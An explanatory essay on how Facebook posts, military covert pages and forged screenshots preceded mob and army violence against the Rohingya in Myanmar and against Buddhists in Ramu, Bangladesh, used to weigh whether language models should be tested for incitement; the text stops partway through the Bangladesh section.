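# Facebook posts and mob violence in Myanmar and Bangladesh as a reason to test language models for incitement

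## What counts as incitement, and why do these cases matter for testing AI models?

In Myanmar and Bangladesh, hateful or false posts on Facebook came before killings, arson and expulsions. Myanmar's army drove hundreds of thousands of Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the west of the country, over the border in 2017, after years of online abuse against them. In Bangladesh, crowds have attacked Hindu and Buddhist homes and temples soon after a post that seemed to insult Islam. Myanmar had a sustained campaign, in which hostile content built up over months and years and changed how people saw a group. The attacks in Bangladesh, by contrast, tend to have a trigger post, a single message, image or rumour that people later say set off the violence.

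Both countries now come up in arguments about language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models are general-purpose, so one that drafts a business letter can also draft a post about a minority. Some people therefore want developers to run incitement evaluations, which test whether a model will produce content that could move people to attack a group, or how well it can. Whether the history supports that demand depends a good deal on what incitement means, because people apply the word to posts that have little in common.

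### Hate speech, incitement and dangerous speech

Hate speech attacks or demeans people because of their ethnicity, religion or another group trait, whether or not it calls for violence. Incitement is speech meant or likely to make an audience discriminate or commit violence. The scholar Susan Benesch uses the term "dangerous speech" for expression that raises the risk that its audience will condone or take part in violence against another group.

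Suppose a man in a hill town posts that all valley people are cheats and that he would never buy a goat from one. This is mild hate speech, but it is not incitement, because he urges nobody to do anything and no reader becomes more likely to harm a valley person that night. If his readers are forty friends who buy goats from valley people every week, it is hard to call the post dangerous speech either.

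A post can also encourage violence without containing an insult. *Defusing Hate* (2016), from the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, points out that a false rumour of a planned attack by a rival group can make violence against that group look like self-defence, even if the people who spread the rumour intend no violence. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) describes posts of roughly this type from Myanmar in 2017. Some called on Buddhists to arm themselves against coming Muslim attacks, and others called on Muslims to do the same against Buddhists.

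Benesch's Dangerous Speech Project distinguishes hate speech from dangerous speech by how each causes harm. Hate speech most obviously hurts the people it describes, when they read or hear it. Dangerous speech does much of its damage indirectly, by persuading one group to fear or hate another. Hate speech can do this too, so the two categories overlap.

To judge how dangerous a piece of speech is, Benesch looks at five elements:

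- the message
- the audience, and how receptive it is to violence
- the social and historical context
- the speaker, and how much influence that person has over the audience
- the medium, which affects how many people see the message and whether they believe it

The project's practical guide, *Dangerous Speech*, lists hallmarks of the message, including dehumanisation and claims that the other group has attacked women and girls. Another is "accusation in a mirror", in which a speaker accuses the target group of planning the kind of violence that the audience might then commit against it.

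Of the elements that make speech dangerous, only the message is text. According to the museum's guide, the message cannot make speech dangerous by itself, and the other elements give it the power to provoke violence. George Washington University's *Countering hate speech* (2021) uses research on persuasion to explain why. The same hateful message affects members of an audience differently depending on what they already believe, and even where hatred grows, moral, legal and political inhibitions can keep people from acting on it. A language model asked for a post supplies the message, but whoever publishes it has to find the other elements.

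### The legal tests

The narrowest test is in the Genocide Convention of 1948. Article III(c) makes "direct and public incitement to commit genocide" punishable, and the statute of the International Criminal Court makes individuals criminally responsible for it, as UNHCR's *Special considerations for hate speech* notes. The UN tribunal for Rwanda defined both adjectives in 1998, when it convicted the mayor Jean-Paul Akayesu. "Direct" means that the speaker specifically provokes listeners to commit the crime. A vague suggestion is not enough, though judges should interpret the words as a local audience would. "Public" means that the speaker addresses people in a public place or reaches the general public through mass media. The speaker must also intend genocide, and the crime is complete even if nobody acts on the words.

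Much hate speech falls outside that test, as the Rohingya case shows. In the International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the judges examined hate speech as part of the facts, with a subsection on a "Facebook military network", and again among the factors relevant to inferring genocidal intent. They considered direct and public incitement separately. According to the guide *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* (2026), the court found by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide, and by 14 votes to one that it had not directly and publicly incited private persons to commit it. The second finding concerns only a state's responsibility for a narrowly defined wrong, so it does not settle whether Facebook posts made attacks more likely.

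Article 20(2) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, covers more than incitement to genocide. It requires states to prohibit by law "advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred" that amounts to "incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence". Speech can therefore meet the definition even if it does not incite violence. Because the provision limits free expression, the threshold is high. In October 2012, experts convened in Morocco by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) tried to define that threshold in the Rabat Plan of Action, which is guidance and does not bind courts. The plan is an appendix to OHCHR's *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013).

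The plan takes its definitions from principles by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19. "Advocacy" requires an intention to promote hatred publicly. "Incitement" refers to statements about national, racial or religious groups that "create an imminent risk of discrimination, hostility or violence" against their members. Six factors determine whether a statement is serious enough to be a crime, and according to OHCHR's *One-pager on "incitement to hatred"* (2022), it must satisfy all six.

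| Rabat factor | What a court examines | Nearest element in Benesch's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Social and political conditions at the time of the statement | Context |
| Speaker | The speaker's standing with the audience | Speaker |
| Intent | Whether the speaker meant to incite; negligence and recklessness do not suffice | None |
| Content and form | How provocative and direct the words are, their style and arguments | Message |
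| Extent | Reach, frequency and means of dissemination; whether the audience could act | Medium, and partly audience |
| Likelihood, including imminence | Whether the speech had a reasonable probability of producing action against the group | The overall judgement of danger |

The intent and likelihood requirements in the table matter most for what follows. The intent requirement excludes many people who spread a rumour, since OHCHR separates advocacy and incitement from "the mere distribution or circulation of material". A shopkeeper who forwards a warning out of fear has committed no crime under this test, however much damage the warning does. The likelihood requirement can be met even if no attack follows, because incitement is an inchoate crime, one that is complete before the intended harm occurs. A conviction for incitement is therefore weak evidence that a post caused an attack, and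 a post that preceded an attack was not necessarily incitement.

States may still restrict some hate speech that falls short of incitement. UN guidance quoted by the Carter Center allows this only if the restriction has a basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim, and is necessary and proportionate. The Rabat experts thought that some less serious speech was cause for concern but should carry no legal sanction. They also complained that authorities often leave real incitement unprosecuted while using vague laws against incitement as cover for persecuting minorities.

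### From a post to an attack

Splitting the process into stages helps explain how a post leads to an attack, which none of these tests describes. In the earlier hill town example, somebody might now claim that valley men will raid the market on Friday.

First, someone creates the content that makes the claim. Second, something lends it credibility, such as the headmaster repeating it or a forged screenshot of a valley man boasting of the plan. Third, people spread it through shares, group chats, phone calls or a loudspeaker. Fourth, someone gathers attackers, which requires a meeting place, a time and perhaps a few trucks. Fifth, the authorities fail to act or are complicit. The police could still stop a crowd on its way to the valley, but the attack goes ahead if they stay at the station or join in.

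Real cases don't follow this causal chain neatly. A sustained campaign may spend years in the first three stages before any crowd forms, while a trigger post can set off all five in an afternoon. In Myanmar, soldiers did much of the killing themselves, so gathering attackers and the complicity of the authorities were largely the same thing. The chain is still useful for asking which stage was the bottleneck, meaning the one that would lead to more attacks if it became easier.

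Suppose people in the hill town write fifty nasty rumours a month and the headmaster repeats one. If they write a hundred and he still repeats only one, nothing changes, because the limit was how few he finds credible. But if nobody in town could write a rumour he would believe, a single competent writer might change a lot.

### How the cases entered AI evaluation

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), known as HELM, is one of the best-known early efforts to test language models broadly. It ran 30 models through 42 sets of tasks. The paper mentions Myanmar in its section on toxicity detection, the task of recognising abusive text that somebody else wrote. It cites a 2018 Reuters investigation by Steve Stecklow and two other reports from that year for the statement that failures in content moderation "have contributed to serious human rights violations",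 with the Rohingya genocide as its example.

The Reuters report therefore served as a reason to test whether models can recognize hate speech well enough to help moderators remove it. A model that fails such a test is a poor filter, but the test doesn't measure whether the model would write the posts itself. The researchers added that some of the moderation failures had been blamed on a lack of human moderators who knew the local languages and cultures, and they worried that automated moderation could make matters worse in languages that models handle badly. They then tested models on reader comments from 50 English-language news sites.

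In HELM's section on disinformation, Liang and colleagues write that false information spread on purpose has helped to "incite genocidal violence", citing a 2020 article by Jenifer Whitten-Woodring and others on Facebook and human rights in Myanmar. To that extent, Myanmar is also a reason for HELM's tests of what models write. They argue that existing disinformation operations "may be bottle-necked by the speed of human authorship", whereas machines can produce text in bulk. They add that effective disinformation also needs a network of accounts or people to spread it, and that if editors have to rework the machine's drafts heavily, a propagandist might as well hire writers. Their reason for testing toxic output in general was different. Earlier studies had found models producing hateful text, some of it linking Islam with violence, in response to innocuous prompts, so ordinary users might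 run into it even with no propagandist involved.

A year later, OpenAI made the link to violence in the system card included in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). A system card describes a model's risks and what the developer did about them. This one compares the released version of GPT-4 with an early version that had few safeguards and could generate hate speech and incitements to violence. Without naming a country or an attack, OpenAI wrote that such content can harm marginalised communities, make online spaces more hostile and, "in extreme cases, precipitate real-world violence and discrimination".

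OpenAI gave its models prompts designed to draw out forbidden content, including hate speech, and used automatic classifiers and human reviewers to estimate how often the models produced it. The company then trained the release version to refuse such requests. It acknowledged that its assessment of harm left out the context in which people use a text, which it said "plays a key role" in whether the text does harm. Under a separate heading, on influence operations, it reported that outside testers thought GPT-4 could rival human propagandists in many domains, especially with a human editor.

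These documents date from 2022 and 2023, and developers have since replaced the models they cover several times, so their measurements are of little use for judging current systems. The reasons they give are less dated. OpenAI named the outcome to fear, and Liang and colleagues suggested how a model might make it more likely. Neither text sets out the steps that would connect Facebook posts in Myanmar to a test of what a model can write.

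### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the case for incitement evaluations that rests on Myanmar and Bangladesh needs five premises.

1. *Posts contributed to the attacks.* It is not enough that the posts came first. Without them there would have been fewer attacks, or smaller ones, or later ones.

2. *The supply of content was, or can become, a bottleneck.* The words "can become" matter. Hateful posts may have been plentiful in Myanmar in 2017 and still be scarce for some other target, in some other language, or for a campaign that has to move faster than its writers can.

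3. *Models ease that bottleneck beyond what people can already do.* This is a claim about added capability, meaning what a person can do with a model beyond what the same person could do with the means already available. Those means include the person's own writing, hired writers, recycled posts and old photographs with new captions.

4. *A test can measure this in a way that predicts harm.* A model's score has to say something about what would happen once a real speaker put the text before a real audience. Otherwise it measures only how unpleasant the text is.

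5. *The result would change decisions at an acceptable cost.* Somebody has to act differently on a bad score, for instance by delaying a release, training the model to refuse or watching how people use it. The costs include the testing itself and the honest requests that a more cautious model would turn down, from moderators, historians and reporters who work with hateful text.

The five premises are separate claims that need different evidence. A historian of Rakhine State could prove the first without having any evidence for the third. The argument needs all five, so it fails if any one of them is false.

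Even if the argument from these cases failed, developers would still have reason to test for hateful output. Hate speech hurts the people it describes even when no crowd gathers, and a company may not want its product to write hate speech for that reason alone. But that reason doesn't depend on the attacks in Myanmar and Bangladesh.

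## What part did Facebook play in the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar?

The state had persecuted the Rohingya for decades before most people in Myanmar saw Facebook. Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022), a report on the company's responsibility, describes how the authorities restricted Rohingya people's travel and their access to schools, hospitals and work. Mass violence also began before most people had internet access. In June 2012, after reports that three Muslim men had raped and murdered a Buddhist woman, a crowd of about 300 stopped a bus in Rakhine State and beat ten Muslim passengers to death. The International Crisis Group, which monitors conflicts, noticed inflammatory posts at the time but thought too few people were online for them to be decisive.

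### Facebook becomes the internet

*How Facebook's Rise Fueled Chaos and Confusion in Myanmar* (McLaughlin, 2018) reports that in 2011 Myanmar had 1.3 million mobile subscribers and less than 1 per cent of people used the internet. The government then opened up the telephone market, which a state monopoly had long dominated. SIM cards, once a luxury, became cheap, and so did smartphones from China. By 2015, McLaughlin writes, mobile penetration had jumped to 56 per cent.

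Most of the new internet users went straight to Facebook. According to Melbourne Asia Review, market researchers estimated that Facebook had 1.2 million users in Myanmar in 2014, and by January 2019 it had 21 million, about 40 per cent of the population. Phone shops sold handsets with the app already installed, and the shopkeeper often set up the account. From July 2016, Facebook and the state-owned operator also offered a text-only version that people could use without paying for data. *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), which Facebook commissioned from the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), found that the country had as many Facebook users as internet users.

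People also had reasons to believe what they read on Facebook. After half a century of censorship, they trusted few other news sources, and the news on Facebook came from friends and relatives. The government made official announcements on the site, and a president announced his resignation there. TIME's *Could Facebook Have Helped Stop the Spread of Hate in Myanmar?* cites a 2017 poll in which 73 per cent of people said they relied on Facebook for news.

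BSR noticed that most people passed on a post by copying its text into a new one, and seldom used the share button. This made rumours harder to trace, because a reader of the copy can't see who wrote the original. If a moderator deletes the original, the copies stay up.

### The Mandalay riot of July 2014

Facebook was still fairly small in Myanmar when the first of the three episodes happened. In Mandalay, the country's second-largest city, a blog falsely accused the Muslim owner of the Sun Teashop of raping a Buddhist woman who worked for him. Some versions accuse two owners. According to McLaughlin, the accusation spread rapidly once it reached Facebook.

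The accusation in the blog post was also a familiar one. Justice Trust, a US rights group that investigated the riot, found that anti-Muslim violence in Myanmar tended to follow a pattern, according to Coconuts' *The 5 most explosive allegations from the new report on communal violence*. First somebody links a Muslim man to a crime, usually against a Buddhist woman, and then nationalist groups use social media to turn the case into a grievance against Muslims in general.

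Wirathu, a well-known monk who had preached against Muslims for years, lent the story credibility. He shared the accusation on his Facebook page and told Burmans, the country's largest ethnic group, to be ready. He later became prominent in Ma Ba Tha, a Buddhist nationalist movement. In a 2016 interview he said that few people would have known his opinions without the internet, although he had always written books and given sermons.

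On the evening of 2 July hundreds of people filled the streets around the teashop. Men carrying machetes and sticks later went through the city on foot and on motorbikes, and rioters burned cars and ransacked shops. Two men died, a Muslim who owned a bicycle shop and a Buddhist who, according to Human Rights Watch (2014), worked for a free funeral service open to all faiths. The Diplomat's *The Meaning of the Mandalay Riots in Myanmar* (2014) reports 14 injured, while McLaughlin gives a figure of around 20.

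Observers disagree about how the attackers came together. McLaughlin writes that the riots would not have happened without Facebook. Justice Trust concluded that organised gangs of armed men had carried out the attacks and made them look like spontaneous mob violence. Lipes (2015) reported in *Myanmar hard-liners sowing unrest to undermine democratic reform* that the group blamed hard-liners in the government who wanted to derail democracy. Human Rights Watch also doubted that the violence came simply from local resentment. A few hours before the violence began, a Buddhist youth association had warned of a plot to provoke it.

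If Justice Trust is right, the post was a pretext, and men who already had machetes and a plan might have found another. The rumour could still have helped the organisers if neighbours believed it and joined in or stayed indoors. But perhaps 1.2 million people used Facebook in a country of more than 50 million, so much of the crowd probably heard the accusation by word of mouth.

The police did better than in earlier riots. The Diplomat describes a quick response, with a curfew and about 362 arrests, and some monks urged the crowds to go home. To try to reach Facebook, an aide to the president telephoned Chris Tun, the head of the consulting firm Deloitte in Myanmar. McLaughlin recounts that Tun spent the night trying to contact someone at Facebook in the United States, but failed. On the third day of the riots, the authorities blocked the site in Mandalay. Global Voices quotes the police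 chief as saying they "wanted to stop the instigation". The violence ended, but the curfew and arrests could explain that just as well as the block could.

In the days before the riot, activists posted warnings in a private Facebook group they shared with company staff, but got no answer. After the authorities blocked the site, Matt Schissler, an academic in Yangon, wrote to a contact at the company and got an immediate reply. A Facebook policy director then flew to Myanmar and promised a Burmese translation of the rules on what users may post. According to McLaughlin, the company took another 14 months to publish one.

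### The chain messages of September 2017

By September 2017 Facebook had spread across the country, and the army was driving the Rohingya out of Rakhine State. Two warnings then began to circulate on Messenger, Facebook's chat application. One warned Buddhists that Muslims would attack around the anniversary of 11 September 2001, and the other warned Muslims that nationalist monks were organising against them. Both messages, mentioned in the first section, urged their readers to arm themselves.

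Mozur's investigation for The New York Times, *A Genocide Incited on Facebook, With Posts From Myanmar’s Military* (2018), gives the best account of where the two rumours came from. Two people told him that the army's intelligence arm had spread both, using popular accounts that posed as news sites and celebrity fan pages. Researchers who followed the campaign thought it was meant to frighten people into looking to the army for protection. Facebook found that fake accounts were spreading the messages on purpose, but Mozur reports that the company did not look for a link to the army then. The evidence that the deception was deliberate is therefore stronger than the evidence about who was behind it.

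The senders seem to have chosen their audiences deliberately. Victoire Rio, a digital-rights researcher who then worked at a technology hub in Yangon, told Amnesty International about an activist for interfaith peace who had received both warnings. Rio inferred that the senders were picking recipients from religious Facebook groups. Her evidence was one person's inbox, but it is hard to see how else the activist would have ended up on both lists.

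Mobs attacked Muslim houses, shopfronts and a mosque in Magway and Taungdwingyi, two towns in central Myanmar. Six civil society groups later described "at least three violent incidents" and widespread fear. Amnesty International's account of the attacks mentions no deaths. The warnings reached people all over the country, but crowds seem to have formed in only a few places. The wording was much the same everywhere, so something else must explain why violence broke out in those places.

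Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later described the episode as a success, telling the news site Vox that the company's systems had detected the messages and "stopped those messages from going through". The six groups replied that they had reported the messages themselves, and that the messages had gone on spreading for days. According to the Myanmar scholar Christina Fink, four days passed between the first messages and their removal. A warning about an attack on a fixed date does most of its harm before that date, so a four-day delay matters more than it would for an ordinary insult.

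### The military's covert pages

Mozur's five informants, who asked for anonymity because they feared for their safety, said the accounts that carried the warnings belonged to an operation that was already several years old. They said as many as 700 people worked in shifts at bases in the hills near the capital, Naypyidaw, where all but the top leaders had to leave their phones at the door.

According to Mozur, the staff put much of their work into building an audience. They set up pages that looked like news outlets or fan pages for pop stars, models and a beauty queen, and ran them until they had large followings. They also took over the page of a wounded army sniper whom the public admired. After building this audience, they used the pages to post false news, lurid photographs and attacks on Muslims. Other accounts spread the material, shouted down critics and stirred up arguments in the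 comments. The staff timed posts for the hours when most people were online.

The posts were often crude, and some showed photographs of corpses with the false claim that Rohingya had killed them. A veteran of the army's older propaganda work recalled a rule from training courses about 15 years earlier: if a quarter of a story is true, people will find the rest easier to believe. Some officers had also studied psychological warfare and computer skills in Russia.

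Facebook confirmed many of these details, which would be weakly supported by anonymous testimony alone. Its head of cybersecurity policy described "clear and deliberate attempts to covertly spread propaganda" that were directly linked to the army. After Mozur questioned the company, it took down more supposed entertainment pages, which had a combined 1.3 million followers.

The UN's Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), which collects evidence for future prosecutions, later examined the network. Its report, *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024), covers 43 pages from July to December 2017, including the 55 days before the army's main campaign began. Facebook had removed all 43 in August 2018, six for their part in human rights violations and 37 because the people running them had hidden who they were.

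The investigators identified posts that met their definition of hate speech and looked at who ran the pages. Many pages shared creators, administrators or editors. Different pages often posted from the same IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection, and the same material sometimes appeared on several pages within minutes. IIMM concluded that the pages formed a single network with clear ties to the army. Visitors to a page can't see these records. In a 2020 update to *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, Warofka (2018), a Facebook manager, wrote that the company had begun to provide IIMM with data it had preserved in 2018.

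The Jakarta Post's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024) reports a total of 10,485 items of hate speech, or about 57 a day across the network. The pages copied one another, so the number of different texts must have been smaller.

The study is strong evidence that the army was secretly publishing hate speech while its soldiers attacked the Rohingya. It doesn't show how much of the anti-Rohingya material on Facebook came from the army, because the investigators started with pages that Facebook had already caught. Counting posts also can't show what readers did after seeing them.

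Much of the hostility toward the Rohingya was posted openly, including on the Facebook pages of Myanmar's leaders. By the end of 2017 the army's commander, Min Aung Hlaing, had more than 1.3 million followers on his page, where he denied that the Rohingya existed as a people of Myanmar. The official page of Aung San Suu Kyi, who led the civilian government, regularly carried graphic photographs of people allegedly killed by Rohingya militants, with a slur for the Rohingya in the text.

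Others published anti-Rohingya stories only for the money. In 2016 Facebook brought its Instant Articles programme to Myanmar, which paid publishers according to how many clicks and views their articles got. Rio found that six of the ten websites with the most engagement on Facebook in Myanmar were legitimate media in 2015, but only two were by 2017 and none by 2018. Many of the clickbait sites that replaced them carried stories claiming that Muslims were hoarding weapons or having too many children, and some of these sites' owners supported the civilian government.

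### Soldiers and crowds

On 25 August 2017 a Rohingya armed group, the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army, attacked security posts in northern Rakhine State. Amnesty International found that its fighters also massacred Hindu villagers. The army responded with what it called "clearance operations", a name that also covers its reprisals after an attack in October 2016. Soldiers and police killed, raped and tortured Rohingya and burned hundreds of villages, and more than 702,000 people fled to Bangladesh. TIME gives an estimate of at least 6,700 deaths in the first month, while DFRLab's *Inauthentic anti-Rohingya Facebook assets in Myanmar removed* (2020) estimates between 10,000 and 25,000 in total.

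An army carried out this violence, and its generals could order troops into a village without the help of a viral post. Amnesty International traces responsibility for the army's crimes to its highest ranks. In September, General Min Aung Hlaing reported on his Facebook page that he had given commanders instructions in Rakhine State. Mark Farmaner, director of the campaign group Burma Campaign UK, told TIME that the violence "would have happened with or without Facebook", though he added that this did not excuse the company.

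Posts could have affected the campaign less directly, for example by making soldiers more willing to commit atrocities. Chris Sidoti, a member of the UN Fact-Finding Mission that investigated the killings, told Amnesty International that dehumanising the victims was an essential step in getting soldiers to take part. That is plausible, but there is little direct evidence of how much Facebook contributed to it. For instance, an infantryman with 5,000 followers posted a slur about Muslims the day after the militants' attack. He plainly held this prejudice, but he could have learned it at home, from a sermon or in the army.

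Facebook may also have contributed to the violence by shaping public opinion. Fink says that people saw only reports of frightened, displaced Buddhists and Hindus, through state media and nationalist Facebook pages, and largely sided with the army. Rio thinks years of propaganda on Facebook helped create that support, but concedes that it is difficult to tie the events in Rakhine to particular posts. A more sceptical public might have made the campaign harder for the generals. It is much less certain that it would have stopped them, because they had ruled for decades without public consent.

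Researchers can at least compare the timing of Facebook activity and the violence. Raymond Serrato studied about 15,000 posts from a Facebook group of 55,000 Ma Ba Tha supporters. Interactions rose by 200 per cent around 24 and 25 August, when the militants attacked. Nationalists might have been preparing the public for what the army would do next, but people reacting to news of the attacks could also have caused the surge.

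Local vigilantes in Rakhine State often joined the army's attacks. One refugee, who was 16 at the time, told Amnesty International that soldiers and Buddhist civilians attacked the back of his group with knives and guns as it walked towards Bangladesh. In its November 2026 judgment on genocide, the International Court of Justice also held Myanmar responsible for failing to prevent and punish the crimes of individuals who acted alongside its security forces, according to *ICJ*, IIMM's page on the case.

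A Facebook post might have given the vigilantes in Rakhine a reason to go out, as one did in Mandalay. But the vigilantes in Rakhine had soldiers with them, so they faced little risk of arrest and had armed help if the victims fought back. Those were strong incentives to take part, even for someone who had never used Facebook.

The link between Facebook posts and mobs is therefore clearest in Mandalay, where two people died, and in the central towns that the chain messages reached. The thousands of killings in Rakhine are linked to Facebook through the army, which wrote many of the posts itself.

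### Ranking, reviewers and warnings

Facebook also decided which posts people saw first. Its News Feed software scores each post for each user, partly by predicting whether that user will react to it, comment on it or share it, and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. The software counts even an angry comment as interest. In a 2019 internal document, which the whistle-blower Frances Haugen later leaked, an employee noted that "a comment that you hate a thing can be seen as a positive signal".

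After the Mandalay riot in 2014, activists ran a campaign called Panzagar, or "flower speech", and Facebook produced a set of stickers that users could put on hateful posts to object to them. Schissler said that the software counted each sticker as a sign that people were enjoying the post, and so showed it to more people.

Amnesty International concludes from such evidence that the ranking system actively promoted hatred of the Rohingya. The general mechanism is well documented, but the evidence that it worked this way in Myanmar in 2017 is mainly testimony. One aid worker remembered seeing the vilest comments first and nothing from anyone who called for calm. The leaked figures come from other places or later years. An internal study from 2016 found that Facebook's recommendations led to 64 per cent of all joins to extremist groups, but that figure appeared in research on German political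 groups. A 2020 document on Myanmar found that more than 70 per cent of the views of a video by Wirathu came from Facebook suggesting it automatically after other videos, two years after the company had supposedly banned him.

Facebook had hardly anyone to check what its software promoted in Myanmar. In mid-2014 it had one Burmese-speaking reviewer for the country, who worked in Dublin. Reuters found that two people at the company could read Burmese in early 2015. An unsigned activist timeline on Time.Graphics, a weaker source, lists four reviewers by November 2015. The table compares these numbers with the site's growth.

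| Date | Burmese-speaking reviewers | Facebook users in Myanmar | Users per reviewer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2014 | 1 | 1.2 million | 1.2 million | Amnesty International; Melbourne Asia Review |
| November 2015 | 4 | 7.5 million | 1.9 million | Time.Graphics |
| April 2018 | 5 | 18 million | 3.6 million | Amnesty International |
| November 2018 | 99 | about 20 million | 200,000 | Warofka; BSR |

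The figure of five Burmese-speaking reviewers in April 2018 comes from the journalists Sheera Frenkel and Cecilia Kang, and it doesn't fit well with Facebook's statements. The company told the US Congress in June 2018 that it had added "dozens" of Burmese-speaking reviewers over the previous two years, and it has never published how many it had during the killings. If the figure of five is roughly right, each reviewer had about three times as many users to cover as in 2014.

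A Rohingya teacher told Amnesty International that he had reported anti-Rohingya content more than 100 times since 2014 and that Facebook had never acted. In June 2017, a visiting Facebook delegation told Rio that reviews took six hours on average. She and her colleagues tested this and found that most of the posts they reported waited more than 48 hours, if anybody reviewed them at all.

The UN Fact-Finding Mission reported a post about a human rights defender four times through Facebook's ordinary channel, while commenters called for the man's death. Each time, Facebook answered that the post broke no rule. The company removed it several weeks later, after the investigators went through a personal contact. Months afterwards, they found at least 16 copies of the post.

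Facebook's enforcement may have been uneven as well as slow. According to Fink, Rohingya bloggers complained that Facebook quickly closed their accounts when they posted graphic photographs of the army's abuses, while Wirathu kept publishing with little consequence.

At least three people raised concerns with Facebook about hate speech or the risk of violence in Myanmar between 2012 and 2015. Htaike Htaike Aung, who worked for a Myanmar technology group, discussed hate speech with a Facebook policy director in November 2012. The journalist Aela Callan raised the matter with a vice-president in California a year later. In March 2015 Schissler gave a presentation at headquarters, and over lunch an employee asked him whether Facebook could contribute to a genocide in Myanmar. He said it was a real possibility. When Amnesty International asked in 2022 what the company had done in those years,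 the company declined to answer because of pending lawsuits.

### What the company admitted and what it removed

Facebook commissioned BSR's assessment in 2018 and paid for it, but BSR kept editorial control. BSR's staff visited Myanmar twice, consulted about 60 people who had been affected by the platform or had a stake in it, and interviewed Facebook employees. BSR found that the site had become useful to people who wanted to incite violence, but that the relationship between posts and harm offline was "not fully understood". It also warned that Facebook's link to the abuses "should not be overestimated", because too much attention to one company could let the government and the army escape responsibility.

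Amnesty International judged the company more harshly, concluding that it "substantially contributed" to the harm. It applied a standard from business and human rights, under which a company contributes to an abuse if it causes, helps or encourages someone else to commit it and the contribution is more than trivial. That depends partly on whether the company raised the risk and whether it should have known. A company can meet this standard even if the killings would have happened without it, so the finding does not contradict BSR's doubts about cause and effect. However, critics rightly pointed out that BSR's work failed to account for the role of the ranking software.

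The company accepted part of the blame. When it published the assessment in November 2018, Warofka agreed that before that year "we weren't doing enough" to keep people from using Facebook to incite violence. He said the company had added staff, made rules against misinformation that could lead to imminent violence, and improved its automatic detection. He also said that most people in Myanmar typed Burmese in a non-standard encoding, which made it harder for software to find hateful text.

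Facebook's own systems found 13 per cent of the hate speech it acted on in Myanmar in the last quarter of 2017, when Rohingya were still fleeing. Users and outside groups found the rest. By the third quarter of 2018, the systems were finding 63 per cent before any user reported it. Both percentages cover only posts on which the company acted, about 64,000 in the later quarter, so they don't measure how much hate speech it missed.

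Facebook made its large removals after most of the Rohingya had left Myanmar. In June 2018 it banned two nationalist monks and the largest Buddhist nationalist organisation. In August it removed 18 accounts, 52 pages and one Instagram account, according to Engadget's *Facebook bans Myanmar military officials following damning UN report*. It also banned Min Aung Hlaing and the army's television network that month. Other covert accounts stayed up. Facebook took down another network in May 2020, and DFRLab found that many of the network's pages and accounts had stirred up hostility toward the Rohingya before, during and after the 2017 campaign. *Myanmar Military Network* (Nimmo, Ronzaud and colleagues, 2020) describes a further removal that October, of just over 70 accounts, pages and other items that Facebook attributed to members of the army.

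After Min Aung Hlaing seized power in a coup in February 2021, Facebook banned the army altogether. A month later, the campaign group Global Witness found that the site was still recommending pages with pro-military content that broke the company's rules.

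## How do Facebook posts turn into mob attacks in Bangladesh?

About nine in ten people in Bangladesh are Muslim. Hindus make up roughly 8 per cent of the population and Buddhists less than 1 per cent. Many attacks on these minorities since 2012 have followed much the same sequence. Someone accuses a Hindu or a Buddhist of insulting Islam on Facebook, and people share a screenshot of the supposed insult. Local leaders call people together, often over a loudspeaker, to demand punishment. The police arrest the accused man or take him away for his own safety, and the crowd attacks homes and temples. The accused man is usually out of reach by then, so most victims are people nobody has accused of anything.

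### Ramu, September 2012

Ramu is a small town in the south-eastern district of Cox's Bazar, near the border with Myanmar. On the evening of 29 September 2012, word spread through the market that Uttam Kumar Barua, a young Buddhist who worked as a deed writer's assistant, had a picture on his Facebook page that insulted the Quran. That night a crowd burned Buddhist temples and wrecked homes across the town.

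In *A devil's design*, an investigation for the Dhaka newspaper The Daily Star, the journalist Manik traced the accusation to a mobile-phone repair shop. The shop's owner told him that a friend, a polytechnic student, had logged in to Facebook there and come across Barua's profile with the picture on it. The two men saved screenshots and showed them to whoever came in. A witness who arrived at about 8.30 found the student explaining the picture to visitors, and told him to stop explaining and just show it.

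The screenshot was a forgery. Somebody had taken a screenshot of Barua's profile and pasted the URL of an anti-Islamic page into the address bar, which made it look as if that page had shared the picture with Barua and 26 other people. The newspaper concluded this after consulting IT and graphics experts. Manik could not establish who had forged it, or whether they had used the shop's computer, which the police had seized.

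People in Ramu could see the picture without a Facebook account. People shared it between phones by Bluetooth, and South Asia Citizens Wire describes photocopies of the page circulating. It was a market day, so many people were there to see it. According to Manik, visitors who knew nothing about Facebook thought the image on the shop's screen was Barua's own page. The details also soon became garbled. South Asia Citizens Wire describes a girl's feet on the open pages of a Quran, whereas DW's *Sectarian violence* (2012) reported a few days later that the picture showed a burnt Quran.

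The first procession set off from near the shop that evening with fewer than a hundred people, according to newspaper reports cited by Gayen, a media scholar at the University of Dhaka. Many more people came later. The Daily Star's *Tearing out the soul* reports that many of the attackers arrived from outside the town in trucks, pickups and three-wheelers. Gayen asks who arranged the transport, given that the shop owner and the student were reportedly at the police station by midnight.

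In The Business Standard's *Ramu violence*, Barua's wife, Reeta, recalls that someone ran to their door at about eight o'clock to warn them of a mob. Her husband went out, and fifteen minutes later he phoned to tell her to leave at once. Bricks were already landing on the tin roof. A neighbour refused to let her in, so she hid in a paddy field until morning with her four-year-old son. She has not heard from her husband since. The newspaper's reporter, who saw the neighbourhood after the attack, noticed that the Muslim houses between the Buddhist ones were untouched.

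Counts of the damage differ, partly because they cover different areas. Manik reports that 12 temples were burned in the attack on Ramu. Zinnat, in *Ramu Mayhem*, counts 19 temples and more than 100 houses, including those in neighbouring areas that mobs attacked the next day. The accounts mention no deaths, but Barua remains missing.

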